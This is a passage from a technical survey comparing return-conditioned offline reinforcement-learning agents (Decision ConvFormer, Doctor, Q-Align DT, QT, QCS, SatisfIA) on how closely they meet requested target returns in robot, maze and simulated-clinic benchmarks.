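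Kim and colleagues had replaced attention altogether. In the simulated robot tasks, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so they saw little reason for a model to spread its attention over 20 steps. To check this, they trained a version for hopper-medium whose attention weights were learned but stayed the same for every input. Those weights became concentrated on the most recent tokens, and the model scored far better than the original.

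Their Decision ConvFormer builds this in. It computes each output from the latest six tokens, which cover two steps:

$$z_p = \sum_{l=0}^{5} w_l \odot x_{p-l}$$

Here $p$ is the position in the sequence, and the learned weights $w_l$ differ between returns, states and actions. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so a large weight on a state doesn't reduce the weight on the return beside it. When Kim and colleagues set the returns-to-go to zero on hopper-medium, this model lost over 40% of its score, which is much closer to what an operator should want.

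Decision ConvFormer also raised the average score over nine robot datasets from 76.4 to 82.2, while cutting the parameters in the part that mixes tokens from 198,000 to 8,000. Kim and colleagues tried six targets per task, some of them 20 times the usual one, and reported the best result, so these scores are weak evidence of control. In Tanaka and colleagues' sweep, Decision ConvFormer had the smallest target error of the older models on both the robots and the games, but a larger one than the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer. On Ant's medium-expert recordings, its return stayed the same whatever the target. A model can perform worse when its return input is zeroed and still not follow the targets an operator would normally set.

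Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, simplify the return input even further. Subtracting one return-to-go from the one before it gives the reward received between them:

$$\hat{R}_{t} - \hat{R}_{t+1} = r_t$$

The older returns-to-go therefore add only past rewards to the information in the latest one, and in the standard theory past rewards don't help an agent that already has its past observations and actions. Wang and colleagues' transformer reads only observations and actions. The latest return-to-go scales and shifts the transformer's final output, much as in the Stepwise Return Aligner, but only once, just before the model predicts the action.

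This raised the average score on the nine robot datasets by about 10%. On hopper-medium the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4, but on halfcheetah-medium only from 42.5 to 43.0. Hiding the older return tokens from an ordinary Decision Transformer gave just 69.1 on hopper-medium, so the way the return enters the network seems to matter more than hiding older return tokens. Wang and colleagues measured only the highest score, not target error.

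Their argument seems to conflict with the Sequence Return Aligner, which uses many past returns and clearly helped on Seaquest. But that component also gives the latest return another way to influence the action, which could account for some of its benefit. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that past rewards can help in practice when two situations look nearly identical but yield very different rewards. This may happen more often with Atari images than with a robot's joint measurements.

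## Doctor: checking each action against the target before taking it

Before taking an action, Doctor checks whether it is likely to earn the requested return, which neither the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer nor Decision ConvFormer does. Pei and colleagues introduced Doctor in *Double Check My Desired Return*, released in August 2025 and revised in June 2026. Doctor keeps a return-conditioned transformer to generate possible actions and adds a value function to estimate the return to expect after each one.

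### One decision

Pei and colleagues train the generator differently from a Decision Transformer. They take four steps of a recorded episode, hide at least 60% of the tokens, and train the network to fill them in using the remaining tokens before and after the gap. They expect this to help with returns that are rare in the recordings. A small extra network, the value head, estimates the value of each action from the transformer's internal output. It is trained with the expectile loss from Implicit Q-Learning, which gives extra weight to high values.

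At run time, Doctor makes each decision as follows:

1. Draw 300 trial targets at random from a narrow band around the return-to-go. The band extends 5% of the highest recorded return in each direction.
2. Feed each trial target to the transformer in place of the real return-to-go, and collect the candidate action $a_i$ that it predicts.
3. Estimate the value $q_i$ of each candidate.
4. Take the candidate whose value is closest to the real return-to-go, the one that minimises $|q_i - \hat{R}_t|$.
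5. Subtract the reward from the return-to-go and start again. (If the values use a discount factor, Doctor also divides the result by it.)

The highest raw return in hopper-medium-replay is 3,192, so the band extends about 160 points each way. For a request of 2,000, the trial targets lie between 1,840 and 2,160.

When the target is higher than the value of every candidate action, the action with the closest value is also the one with the highest value. Doctor then acts like an ordinary greedy agent, choosing among the actions the transformer generated.

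### What the guarantee covers

The revised paper proves a bound on the error of a single decision. Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of an action, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the value head makes on any candidate. Then

$$|Q(a_{\text{chosen}}) - \hat{R}_t| \;\le\; \min_i |Q(a_i) - \hat{R}_t| + 2\varepsilon$$

The first term is the gap that would remain if Doctor always chose the candidate closest to the target. The checker's error counts twice because it can make that candidate look farther from the target than it is and another candidate look closer. Suppose the target is 40, the closest candidate is worth 41, and estimates can be off by 3. The checker might estimate that candidate at 44, which is 4 points off target, and a candidate worth 33.1 at 36.1, which is only 3.9 off. Doctor would then choose the second candidate and miss the target by 6.9, just under the bound of 1 + 2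 × 3 = 7.

Extra candidates can shrink only the first term, and they may increase the second, since each one is another chance for a wrong estimate to match the target. The value head also takes the trial target as input, along with the rest of the sequence, so its estimate isn't independent of the target and could partly repeat it instead of predicting the action's return.

A more basic limitation is that the bound covers only one step. An action's value depends on how the agent plays afterwards, and Doctor does not play the way its value function assumes, because at the next step it again picks the action whose estimated value is closest to the remaining target return.

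### Asking for 2

Doctor's rule can miss an achievable target even when it has perfect values from Q-learning and considers every move. In the two-step game, the player takes 0, 1 or 3 points at each step, and these moves are worth 3, 4 and 6 respectively at step one. If the request is 2, the closest value is 3, so the agent takes 0 points. It then needs 2 points from its last move, and 1 and 3 are equally close, so it finishes with 1 or 3 points, although taking 1 point at each step would have given exactly 2.

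The checker worked correctly here, but every first-step value again assumes that the player will take 3 next. Pei and colleagues argued in the 2025 version that choosing the action whose optimal value is closest to the target aligns the expected return with the request, but this holds only if the agent plays optimally from then on.

Doctor's own values are less extreme, because its expectile is 0.7 for the robots, 0.8 for EpiCare and 0.9 for mazes, instead of close to 1. If all second moves are equally common in the records, the rule gives these scores:

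| Request | Best-case values | Expectile 0.7 | Average values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 or 4 | 2 or 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Using average values fixes the request for 2 but breaks the request for 3. No column is right for every request, because no single assumption about the second move works for all of them. Most requests still succeed because the last move can correct for much of what happened before.

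A longer game gives the agent more room to correct its total, but it may earn its points unevenly. Suppose the game has ten steps and the operator asks for 15. With best-case values, every first move looks worth at least 27, so the agent takes 0. It keeps taking 0 for five steps, until it can reach 15 only by taking 3 on each of the five remaining steps, which it does. The total is exactly 15, but an animator who wanted a steady walk would get a robot that stands still and then sprints.

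Sampling close to the request helps with both problems. The highest score in the two-step game is 6, so the band extends 0.3 each way, and a request for 2 gives trial targets between 1.7 and 2.3. A generator that has learned all nine episodes should output 1 as the first action for all of these targets, because 1 + 1 is the only way to score 2. Doctor then doesn't have 0 as an option, so it takes 1, has 1 point left to collect, and takes 1 again.

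This decision is better, but its guarantee is weaker. With all three moves available, the best candidate's value is 1 point from the target. With only "take 1" available, the gap is 2 points, yet the episode scores exactly what the operator asked for. The narrow band works here because it leaves the choice to the generator. If the target has little effect on the generator, the candidates may all be similar, and the checker has little to choose from.

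### Removing the best recordings

To test requests for returns higher than any in the training data, Pei and colleagues removed increasing proportions of the highest-scoring episodes from hopper-medium-replay and trained Doctor on the rest. They tried a range of targets below and above the highest remaining return, with ten episodes per evaluation and five training runs. The comparison included a Decision Transformer, the Masked Trajectory Model and QT. The Masked Trajectory Model uses the same fill-in-the-gaps training as Doctor but has no checker. QT is a transformer trained with a value function, which it uses to maximise the score rather than match a requested one.

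Doctor's scores stayed closest to the targets, including for some targets above any score left in the data. On walker2d-medium-replay, removing just the top 5% of episodes badly hurt both the Decision Transformer and the Masked Trajectory Model. QT still got high scores but was poor at hitting intermediate targets. These results come from plots, which show the pattern clearly but don't give exact errors.

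An agent can follow a request that no recorded episode fulfilled if its value function can stitch together parts of different episodes. When the two-step records contain only 3 + 0 and 0 + 3, both returns are 3, so they don't help the generator distinguish between the opening moves. A checker with an expectile near 1 values the move that earns 3 immediately at 6 and the other at 3. If the operator asks for 6 and both moves are among the candidates, the checker picks the first. Stitching also shows up in D4RL's three maze tasks, where Doctor averages 93 and the Decision Transformer 14. On the nine standard robot datasets, Doctor averages 85.5, about the same as QT, so the better control doesn't reduce peak performance.

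Pei and colleagues also removed parts of Doctor to see which mattered. The table gives the average absolute error on the medium recordings:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Doctor | 16.2 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Without the checker | 26.2 | 12.9 | 28.6 |
| Without random masking | 32.3 | 14.5 | 24.1 |

The HalfCheetah result is the most interesting because changing the network barely helped on those recordings, where nearly all the episodes have similar scores. A value function also learns from the reward at each step, so it may be able to distinguish a slower stride from a faster one even when the total scores are similar. That would explain why the checker helps, though the experiment doesn't show this directly. Random masking mattered at least as much as the checker on two of the three robots. The Hopper differences are small compared with the variation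 between the three training runs.

The paper doesn't give a unit for these errors. If they are D4RL points, an error of 16.2 is still more than a third of the range of returns in halfcheetah-medium, which runs from 0 to 45. If the range is 100, the error is about a sixth of it.

The 2025 version compares Doctor with earlier models on six datasets:

| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned version | QT | Doctor |
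|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 | 20.2 | 5.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 12.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 | 8.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 8.1 | 4.0 | 28.1 | 7.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 | 30.5 | 16.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 16.3 | 6.5 | 17.6 | 10.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 23.6 | 10.8 | 36.8 | 12.0 |

Doctor has the lowest total error only because of halfcheetah-medium, and the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer has lower error on the other five datasets. The comparison may not be fair to either model. The halfcheetah-medium errors for the two older transformers are identical to those Tanaka and colleagues published, so Pei and colleagues probably copied them. Tanaka and colleagues excluded the extremes of the recorded returns when they set their targets, while Doctor's targets run from zero to the highest return.

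Pei and colleagues point out that Doctor is compatible with the Return-Aligned version, since Doctor changes how the agent chooses an action and the Return-Aligned version changes the network. A generator that follows its target more closely should give the checker better candidates, but they did not test the combination.

### More candidates, and what they cost

On hopper-medium-replay with the top 10% of episodes removed, Pei and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10, 100 and 300 candidates. With two, Doctor followed the target poorly, much like an ordinary return-conditioned model. Its results moved closer to the diagonal as the number of candidates grew. In the revised paper's analysis, the gap left by the candidates shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ candidates. Pei and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation that depends on the analysis's assumptions, and say the experiment doesn't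 prove the exact rate.

Checking adds little time because the network processes all the candidates in parallel. In the 2025 version's timings, Doctor took 0.013 seconds per decision and the Decision Transformer took 0.010. Doctor trained faster, at 1.35 seconds per batch against 2.13, probably partly because it used a context of 4 steps instead of 20.

Results in a small maze were more mixed. The agent earns $e^{-d}$ at each of 300 steps, where $d$ is its distance from a goal. Requests for 10, 40 and 80 gave returns of 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. The return almost exactly matched the highest request but was nearly four times the lowest.

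Some of that miss may have been unavoidable, since an agent earns reward even by standing still. To finish with 10 points, it would have to stay at least 3.4 units from the goal on average, and a small maze may not have room for that. The revised paper uses the maze only to illustrate how behaviour changes with the target.

### EpiCare

The medical test uses a simulator from *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024), designed around common difficulties of treating patients over time. A simulated disease has 16 hidden states, but the agent sees only eight symptoms. The agent chooses among 16 treatments and can give a patient at most eight in a row. A treatment may cure some states and do nothing for others. If a symptom becomes too severe, the episode ends in an adverse event. Hargrave and colleagues generate each disease at random and recommend testing on several, because a method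 that suits one may not suit another.

Pei and colleagues trained on records from EpiCare's standard-of-care policy, which imitates a careful clinician. It doesn't know the hidden state, but it tracks how well each treatment has worked for the current patient and avoids treatments that would worsen an already severe symptom. They then asked for 0.4 and 0.8 times the highest return in the records, and evaluated each model on 1,000 simulated patients. These are Doctor's results compared with plain imitation of the records:

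| Target | Clinical return | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (0.4 of the maximum) | +22% | −52% |
| Aggressive (0.8 of the maximum) | +65% | −40% |

The Decision Transformer and the Masked Trajectory Model scored about the same as imitation and hardly responded to the target. Luck may be part of the reason, since a recorded patient who did well may simply have had a disease state that suited the first treatment. A high return is then weak evidence about which treatment to choose.

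Doctor's return was higher with the aggressive target than with the moderate one, but only by about 35% (1.65 versus 1.22). The aggressive target was twice the moderate one, so Doctor must have missed at least one of them by a wide margin.

The evidence on adverse events is weaker still, because they are rare. Hargrave and colleagues report 31 per 10,000 patients for the standard-of-care policy. If imitation has about the same rate, 1,000 patients would have about three adverse events under it and between one and two under either of Doctor's settings. Even across eight diseases and three training runs, 24,000 patients in all, the expected counts would be roughly 74 for imitation, 36 for the moderate target and 45 for the aggressive one. The improvement over imitation looks real, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two settings.

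Luck can also make the checker overvalue an action. In the 2025 version, the expectile applies to an action's whole outcome, including random events, not just to the choice of the next action. The small gamble in the one-step game averages −2.5, but an expectile of 0.8 values it at −0.4. A checker with that error would score the gamble as a good match for a request of 0. In a clinic, it could overestimate a treatment that sometimes works very well but often fails.

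### What a simulated clinic can show

Researchers can use EpiCare to test whether a model responds to its target when the agent can't see the patient's true condition and outcomes depend on chance, difficulties that the D4RL robot tasks mostly lack. They can also count harms without putting anyone at risk. But a return of 40 is a strange medical instruction.

Hargrave and colleagues scale returns so that immediate remission is worth 100. Each unsuccessful treatment lowers the return by at most 12.5 points, including the penalty for symptoms, so a patient who recovers with a return of 40 must first have had at least five failed treatments. A policy could instead average 40 by curing some patients quickly and others not at all, but a clinician would not call either approach cautious treatment.

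Adverse events barely affect the average return. Each one subtracts 100 points on this scale, but at 31 per 10,000 patients they lower the average by only 0.3. So a clinician who sets a lower target return is requesting fewer or slower recoveries far more than safety. A separate limit on harm, as in the Constrained Decision Transformer, would express the clinician's wish for safety more directly.

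The choice of training records matters too. Hargrave and colleagues recommend records from simulated clinical trials. These trials assign treatments partly at random, so their records show what happens when a clinician tries something different. On one disease, Conservative Q-Learning scored 79.4 after training on trial records and 54.3 after training on standard-of-care records, while the standard-of-care policy scored 47.8. Doctor used standard-of-care records, so its advantage over imitation might be larger or smaller with trial records.

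Those trials had 131,072 simulated patients per disease, while the largest real trial of this type had 2,876. With 2,048 patients, Conservative Q-Learning scored 38.1 on the same disease, below standard care. A model that must learn several levels of performance may well need more data than one that learns only the best. Conservative Q-Learning's average score also fell from 77 to 61 when Hargrave and colleagues made patients with the same disease state respond differently to treatment.

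Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that research on reinforcement learning for medical treatment measures success inconsistently and lacks simple baselines. Pei and colleagues do compare Doctor with imitation and report harm separately from return. But sweeping over target returns requires running the policy, which in a hospital would mean treating patients with it.

The usual alternative is to estimate a policy's return from existing records. Hargrave and colleagues tested five estimation methods and found them reliable only for policies that stayed close to the recorded behaviour. For Conservative Q-Learning, the typical error ranged from 11 to 106 points, depending on the method, and many estimates exceeded the highest possible return of 100. With such errors, a hospital could not tell in advance whether requesting a return of 40 would produce 40 or 80.

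## Q-Align DT: six models compared, and a penalty for ignoring the target

Yang and Zhang tested six models on simulated robots at many target returns, using the nine standard D4RL datasets. They retrained five earlier models with each model's official code and added their own, Q-Align DT. The targets ran from the return of a random policy to that of an expert in steps of 100, which gives about 32 targets for Hopper and about 124 for HalfCheetah.

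The table shows the average target error (root-mean-square) and the average best score, both in D4RL points. Most of the best scores come from the models' original papers.

| Model | Best score | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 82.0 | 18.6 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-Align DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

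An agent that always scored 50, regardless of the score requested, would have an error of 28.9 on this test. QT and QCS had larger errors than that, although their best scores were far above the plain Decision Transformer's. Q-Align DT had the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets, and the Return-Aligned model had the lowest on the other two, both Hopper recordings.

The Return-Aligned model ranks below Decision ConvFormer only because of one result, an error of 50 on halfcheetah-medium-replay. Without that dataset, its average error would be about 14, compared with 16.5 for Decision ConvFormer.

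### Higher scores, worse control

QT and QCS both add a value function to the training of a return-conditioned transformer. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced QT to give the Decision Transformer the ability to stitch. Its loss is

$$L = (\hat{a} - a)^2 - \alpha\, Q(s, \hat{a})$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $\hat{a}$ the predicted one. This is nearly the TD3+BC objective, with a transformer that reads a target return in place of a plain policy network.

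The second term does not contain the target, so minimizing the loss can produce a higher score than the one requested. Suppose a one-step game lets the player take any amount from 0 to 3 points, the records contain 0, 1 and 3, and the value of an action is the points it earns. For a request of $g$, the loss is smallest at $g + \alpha/2$, or at 3 if $g + \alpha/2$ is above 3. With $\alpha = 2$, the player takes 1 point when asked for 0 and 2 points when asked for 1.

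QCS changes the weight from one episode to the next. In *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the weight on the value term is

$$\alpha = \lambda\,(R^* - R)$$

where $R$ is the return of the recorded episode and $R^*$ is the best possible return. The reason for this choice is that value functions learn badly from expert data. When all the recorded actions are similar and equally good, the network tends to assign the same value to every action, including terrible ones. A policy that simply maximised the learned value scored 52.8 on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data but −4.1 on its expert data, where the Decision Transformer scored 91.4. So QCS imitates the good episodes and relies on the value function for the poor ones.

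That is sensible for getting a high score and close to the worst possible choice for control. For HalfCheetah, QCS sets $R^*$ to 11,000, so an episode that earned 1,000 gets ten times the weight of one that earned 10,000. The poor episodes are the only examples of how to earn a low return, and the value term distorts those most. In the one-step game, with $\lambda = 1$:

| Request | Imitation only | QT, $\alpha = 2$ | QCS |
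|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On the real benchmark, the effect can be much stronger. QT's error on Walker2d's medium-expert recordings was 63.7, the same error an agent would get if it scored about 107 at every target. The plain Decision Transformer's error there was 18.9.

QT has a second feature that makes it less likely to follow requests. At run time it feeds several target returns to the network and takes whichever action has the highest estimated value. But on walker2d-medium-replay, Hu and colleagues found that adding only this selection raised the score from 79.4 to 87.6, while adding only the value term in training raised it to 97.7. QCS has no such selection and follows requests about as badly, so the training term is probably enough to cause the problem.

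This result is better supported than the exact ranking of the other models, because QT also did worse than the Decision Transformer on five of the six datasets in Pei and colleagues' comparison.

### One robot, three measurements

The published errors for the plain Decision Transformer on HalfCheetah seem to contradict each other. In the 2021 sweep, Chen and colleagues found an almost perfect match on the medium-replay recordings. Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 7.2 on the same recordings, and Yang and Zhang measured 30.9.

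Much of the gap comes from the choice of targets. Tanaka and colleagues' scale covers only recorded returns, which span 45 D4RL points here, so their error of 7.2 on that scale is at most about 3 D4RL points. Yang and Zhang used the same targets for all three HalfCheetah datasets, from −280 to 12,135 (0 to 100 on the D4RL scale). The best episode in medium-replay scores 42 D4RL points, so more than half of their targets for that dataset were higher than any recorded return.

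We can work out how much this matters. If a model follows every request perfectly up to a ceiling $c$ and then stays there, its error over evenly spaced targets from 0 to 100 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(100 - c)^3}{300}}$$

If it ignores the request and always scores $c$, the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2}{12} + (c - 50)^2}$$

The next table takes each model's score at the end of training as its ceiling.

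| HalfCheetah model and data | Ceiling | Error if perfect up to the ceiling | Error if always at the ceiling | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, medium-replay | 38.9 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Decision Transformer, medium | 42.2 | 25.4 | 29.9 | 29.2 |
| Decision Transformer, medium-expert | 91.6 | 1.4 | 50.6 | 19.8 |
| Q-Align DT, medium | 64.8 | 12.1 | 32.4 | 12.4 |
| Q-Align DT, medium-expert | 96.6 | 0.4 | 54.8 | 1.2 |

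On medium-replay, perfect control and no control differ by only 3 points of error, so a result near 31 is weak evidence about how the model handles requests it could meet. The result matches a flat line exactly, but it would also match a model that followed requests perfectly up to 39 and dropped back to about 34 when asked for more.

Such a drop is plausible. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) found that return-conditioned models can get much worse when asked for returns above those in the data. Such a drop would also explain why Chen and colleagues got better HalfCheetah scores with their half-expert target. The Return-Aligned model's error of 50 on these recordings is hard to explain any other way. The model must have averaged only about 10 when asked for more than the data contained, yet Tanaka and colleagues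 measured an error of 1.8 within the recorded range.

The papers still partly disagree. Yang and Zhang describe the HalfCheetah models as almost insensitive to the target return. That fits the flat line better than the drop, but a flat line can't produce the 7.2 that Tanaka and colleagues report. Differences in training could explain this. The 2021 result is easier to accept if its targets stayed close to the recorded returns, but it has no error figure.

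Both later papers report poor control on the narrow medium recordings, but their errors are on different scales. Tanaka and colleagues' 36.9 is at most 17 D4RL points, so it is a smaller miss than Yang and Zhang's 29.2. The medium-expert data gives the fairest test on the wide range because nearly every target is within reach, so the Decision Transformer's error of 19.8 there is a real failure to follow the target.

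### A penalty on the order

Q-Align DT also uses a value function, but to compare two actions instead of to push every action upwards. For each stretch of recorded behaviour, training goes as follows:

1. Predict an action $\hat{a}$ from the recorded returns-to-go.
2. Add a random amount $\delta$, positive or negative, to every return-to-go in the context, and predict again to get $\hat{a}^\delta$.
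3. Estimate the value of both actions in the same state.
4. If the request went up and the value went down, or the reverse, add the difference to the loss.

In symbols, with $L_{\text{copy}}$ for the usual imitation loss (which here also covers predicting states):

$$L = L_{\text{copy}} + \lambda \sum \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\delta)\,(Q^\delta - Q) < 0\big]\; \big|Q^\delta - Q\big|$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first action has a value of 50:

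| Change in the request | Value of the new action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| +1,000 | 58 | 0 |
| +1,000 | 44 | 6 |
| −1,000 | 53 | 3 |
| +1,000 | 50 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the setting for Hopper and Walker2d, the second row adds 1.8 to the loss. Training holds the original value fixed, so the correction applies only to the action under the changed request.

The last row shows a weakness in the method. A network that completely ignores the target gives the same action both times and incurs no penalty, because the penalty applies only to responses in the wrong direction. The method still works in practice, probably because a network's output always depends at least slightly on the target. These small accidental responses will often be in the wrong direction, and training removes those, while the penalty doesn't affect the ones in the right direction. On halfcheetah-medium, raising the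 penalty weight from 0 to 1 raised the best score from 42.8 to 61.7.

Yang and Zhang tried rewarding correct responses as well, so that the network would keep widening the gap between high and low requests. The best score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper's medium data and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker2d's. As the actions become more extreme, they presumably reach a range where the value estimates are wrong.

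The random shifts have a standard deviation of 15,000 points of return for HalfCheetah, which is more than the gap between random and expert performance, and 10,000 for the other two robots. Most comparisons are therefore between a recorded request and an unrealistic one. With a much smaller standard deviation of 500, the score on halfcheetah-medium was 43.3, about the same as with no penalty.

### Training the value function on raised requests

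A value function that reflects only the recorded behaviour gives poor guidance about better play. Yang and Zhang therefore keep training it alongside the transformer, with the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \hat{a}')$$

where $\hat{a}'$ is the action the transformer predicts in the next state after a fixed increase in the request. (They train two value networks and use the lower estimate.) With no increase, the result stays close to the value of the recorded behaviour. With a very large one, it approaches the value of the best play the data supports, at least under the idealised assumptions of their proof. The size of the increase has much the same role as the expectile in Implicit Q-Learning.

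Freezing the value function after its initial training raised the average error on the medium recordings from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase came from low targets, where the robot failed within the first few steps and earned almost no reward. So the value function needs to cover good play even if the operator only wants weak play.

The size of the increase also affects the trade-off between peak score and control. On halfcheetah-medium, larger increases generally raised the best score but made the target error slightly worse. An increase near zero was bad for both, again because of failures at low targets. Q-Align DT gives up less control than QT and QCS to reach a high score, because the pressure towards high value no longer applies equally to every target.

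Yang and Zhang also put a small convolution, which mixes information from six neighbouring tokens, into each attention layer. Their ablation separates its effect from that of the penalty:

| Version | Average target error |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 |
| With the convolution | 19.3 |
| With the penalty | 12.8 |
| With both | 9.1 |

The penalty matters most, but training with it took 6 hours 22 minutes, 38% longer than the Decision Transformer's 4 hours 36 minutes. The Return-Aligned model took 28% longer than the Decision Transformer.

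### Why the levels match

The penalty does not depend on the level of the return. A model that scored 50, 60 and 70 when asked for 20, 50 and 80 could incur no penalty, because its results would be in the right order. Yet Q-Align DT's error on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data is 1.2 points.

Yang and Zhang's theory doesn't account for the measured error falling by more than half. They show that requiring the right order leaves fewer possible policies, and a bound from Brandfonbrener and colleagues says that fewer policies allow a smaller error. With three actions and three request levels, there are 27 ways to assign an action to each level in a given state, and 10 of them are in the right order. But the bound depends on the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of policies, so going from 27 to 10 lowers it by only about 9%.

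The imitation loss provides some of the calibration. On medium-expert data, a request near 4,770 matches many recordings of the medium runner, and a request near 10,656 matches the expert. Copying therefore sets the agent's return at those two requests, and the penalty makes its return rise with the request between them.

That can't be the whole explanation, because halfcheetah-medium fixes only one level, and Q-Align DT's error there is almost exactly what perfect control up to its ceiling would give. The run-time subtraction of rewards probably does the rest. Let $G_n$ be the return-to-go with $n$ steps left, so that the pace needed is $G_n/n$. Suppose the runner is badly calibrated and always earns $k$ times that pace:

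$$G_{n-1} = G_n \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With $k = 0.5$, the runner starts at half the right speed. It falls behind, so the pace it needs rises and it speeds up. After 1,000 steps it has earned 98% of the target, provided it can run fast enough at the end. With $k = 1.5$, it starts too fast, slows down, and finishes almost exactly on target. A strong enough response in the right direction can therefore produce the right total even if the response is the wrong size.

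An ordinary Decision Transformer performs the same subtraction, but the correction doesn't help if the runner's speed barely depends on the return-to-go. The explanation also fits the earlier observation that the Q-Align runner delays earning its reward until late in the episode, as a runner with $k$ below 1 would. This is still an inference, because no experiment has removed the subtraction.

Q-Align DT depends on a value function that ranks actions correctly. The function's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with actual returns on hopper-medium but only 0.26 on one of the AntMaze tasks, where the robot gets a reward only for reaching the goal. Q-Align DT scored 73.2 on that task, below QT's 83.7. Yang and Zhang acknowledge that the method needs more work where rewards are rare.

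### Asking for a speed

HalfCheetah runs faster under higher targets, so Yang and Zhang also used the target return to control its speed directly, in a benchmark called HalfCheetah-Vel. The robot must hold a requested speed between 0 and 3 for 200 steps, and at each step it loses reward in proportion to the difference between its speed and the requested one.

They trained the return-conditioned models on the ordinary medium-expert recordings, with no examples of this task. To turn a speed into a target return, they tried 40 candidate returns at the slowest speed and 40 at the fastest, kept the best of each, and interpolated for the speeds between. They call this zero-shot transfer because the network gets no further training, but the operator still needs trial runs. With only 5 candidates, Q-Align DT's result worsened modestly, from −142.3 to −158.5.

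| Model | Training data | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-DT, with a short expert example | The speed task | −38.6 |
| MACAW | The speed task | −121.6 |
| Q-Align DT | Ordinary running | −142.3 |
| Prompt-DT, without the example | The speed task | −188.4 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | Ordinary running | −754.7 |
| Decision ConvFormer | Ordinary running | −756.7 |
| Decision Transformer | Ordinary running | −764.6 |
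| QT | Ordinary running | −824.6 |
| QCS | Ordinary running | −1,298.7 |

Prompt-DT is a Decision Transformer whose input can also include a few steps of expert behaviour at the desired speed, and MACAW is a method for adapting quickly to new tasks. Both had the advantage of training on the task itself.

A return of −755 over 200 steps is a loss of almost 4 points per step. The medium runner in the recordings earns about 4.8 points per step, mostly from speed, so the older models were probably running at roughly their usual pace when asked to walk. Q-Align DT lost 0.7 points per step. Speeds from 0 to 3 are slower than nearly everything in its training data, so this result is the best evidence that it can meet requests below the recorded range.

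Q-Align DT's lead was smaller at requested speeds from 4 to 10, over 1,000 steps. It lost an average of 1.6 per step, compared with 2.5 for the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer did slightly better than Q-Align DT at a speed of 6, and the Return-Aligned model did clearly better at 7. The Decision Transformer's loss fell steadily from 4.1 to 2.4 per step as the requested speed rose from 8 to 10, as it would if the robot always ran at about the same speed, somewhere above 10.

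## Aspiration-based agents: value-based methods that accept a target

All six models in Yang and Zhang's comparison learn by imitating recorded actions, even the ones that also train a value function. But an agent can also follow a request without a sequence model, using value functions alone. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim for a requested expected return, which the project calls an aspiration. However, the project's guarantee applies only to agents that plan with a correct model of their environment, and its learning agents have had much less success.

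### A range for every action

Ordinary Q-learning gives each action a single value, which assumes the best possible play afterwards. The SatisfIA planner computes two, the highest and the lowest expected return that can follow the action:

$$Q^{\max}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \max_{a'} Q^{\max}(s',a')\right], \qquad Q^{\min}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \min_{a'} Q^{\min}(s',a')\right]$$

In the two-step game, the first moves have these ranges:

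| First move | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Take 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Take 3 | 3 | 6 |

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe a general planner for several scores at once. With only one score, each decision comes down to this:

1. Give every action its own target, which is the current target if the action's range contains it and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
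2. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current target and one whose target is no lower.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
4. Note how far up its range the chosen action's target was, and set the next target equally far up the next state's range.

Suppose the operator asks for a return of 5, which no single episode can produce. Taking 3 is the only first move whose range contains 5, so the agent takes 3. That range runs from 3 to 6, and the target is two thirds of the way up. At step two, the remaining return can be anything from 0 to 3, so the agent aims for the point two thirds of the way up, which is 2. No move earns 2, so the agent picks 1 or 3 with equal probability. Half its episodes return 4 and half return 6, for an average of 5.

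The second step works because it preserves the average. If $t$ is the chosen action's target and $\lambda$ is its position in the range, then

$$\lambda = \frac{t - Q^{\min}(s,a)}{Q^{\max}(s,a) - Q^{\min}(s,a)}, \qquad t' = V^{\min}(s') + \lambda\left[V^{\max}(s') - V^{\min}(s')\right]$$

where $V^{\min}$ and $V^{\max}$ are the ends of the next state's range. Averaging $r + t'$ over everything that could happen next gives $Q^{\min} + \lambda(Q^{\max} - Q^{\min})$, which is $t$ again. The same argument applies at every later step until the episode ends.

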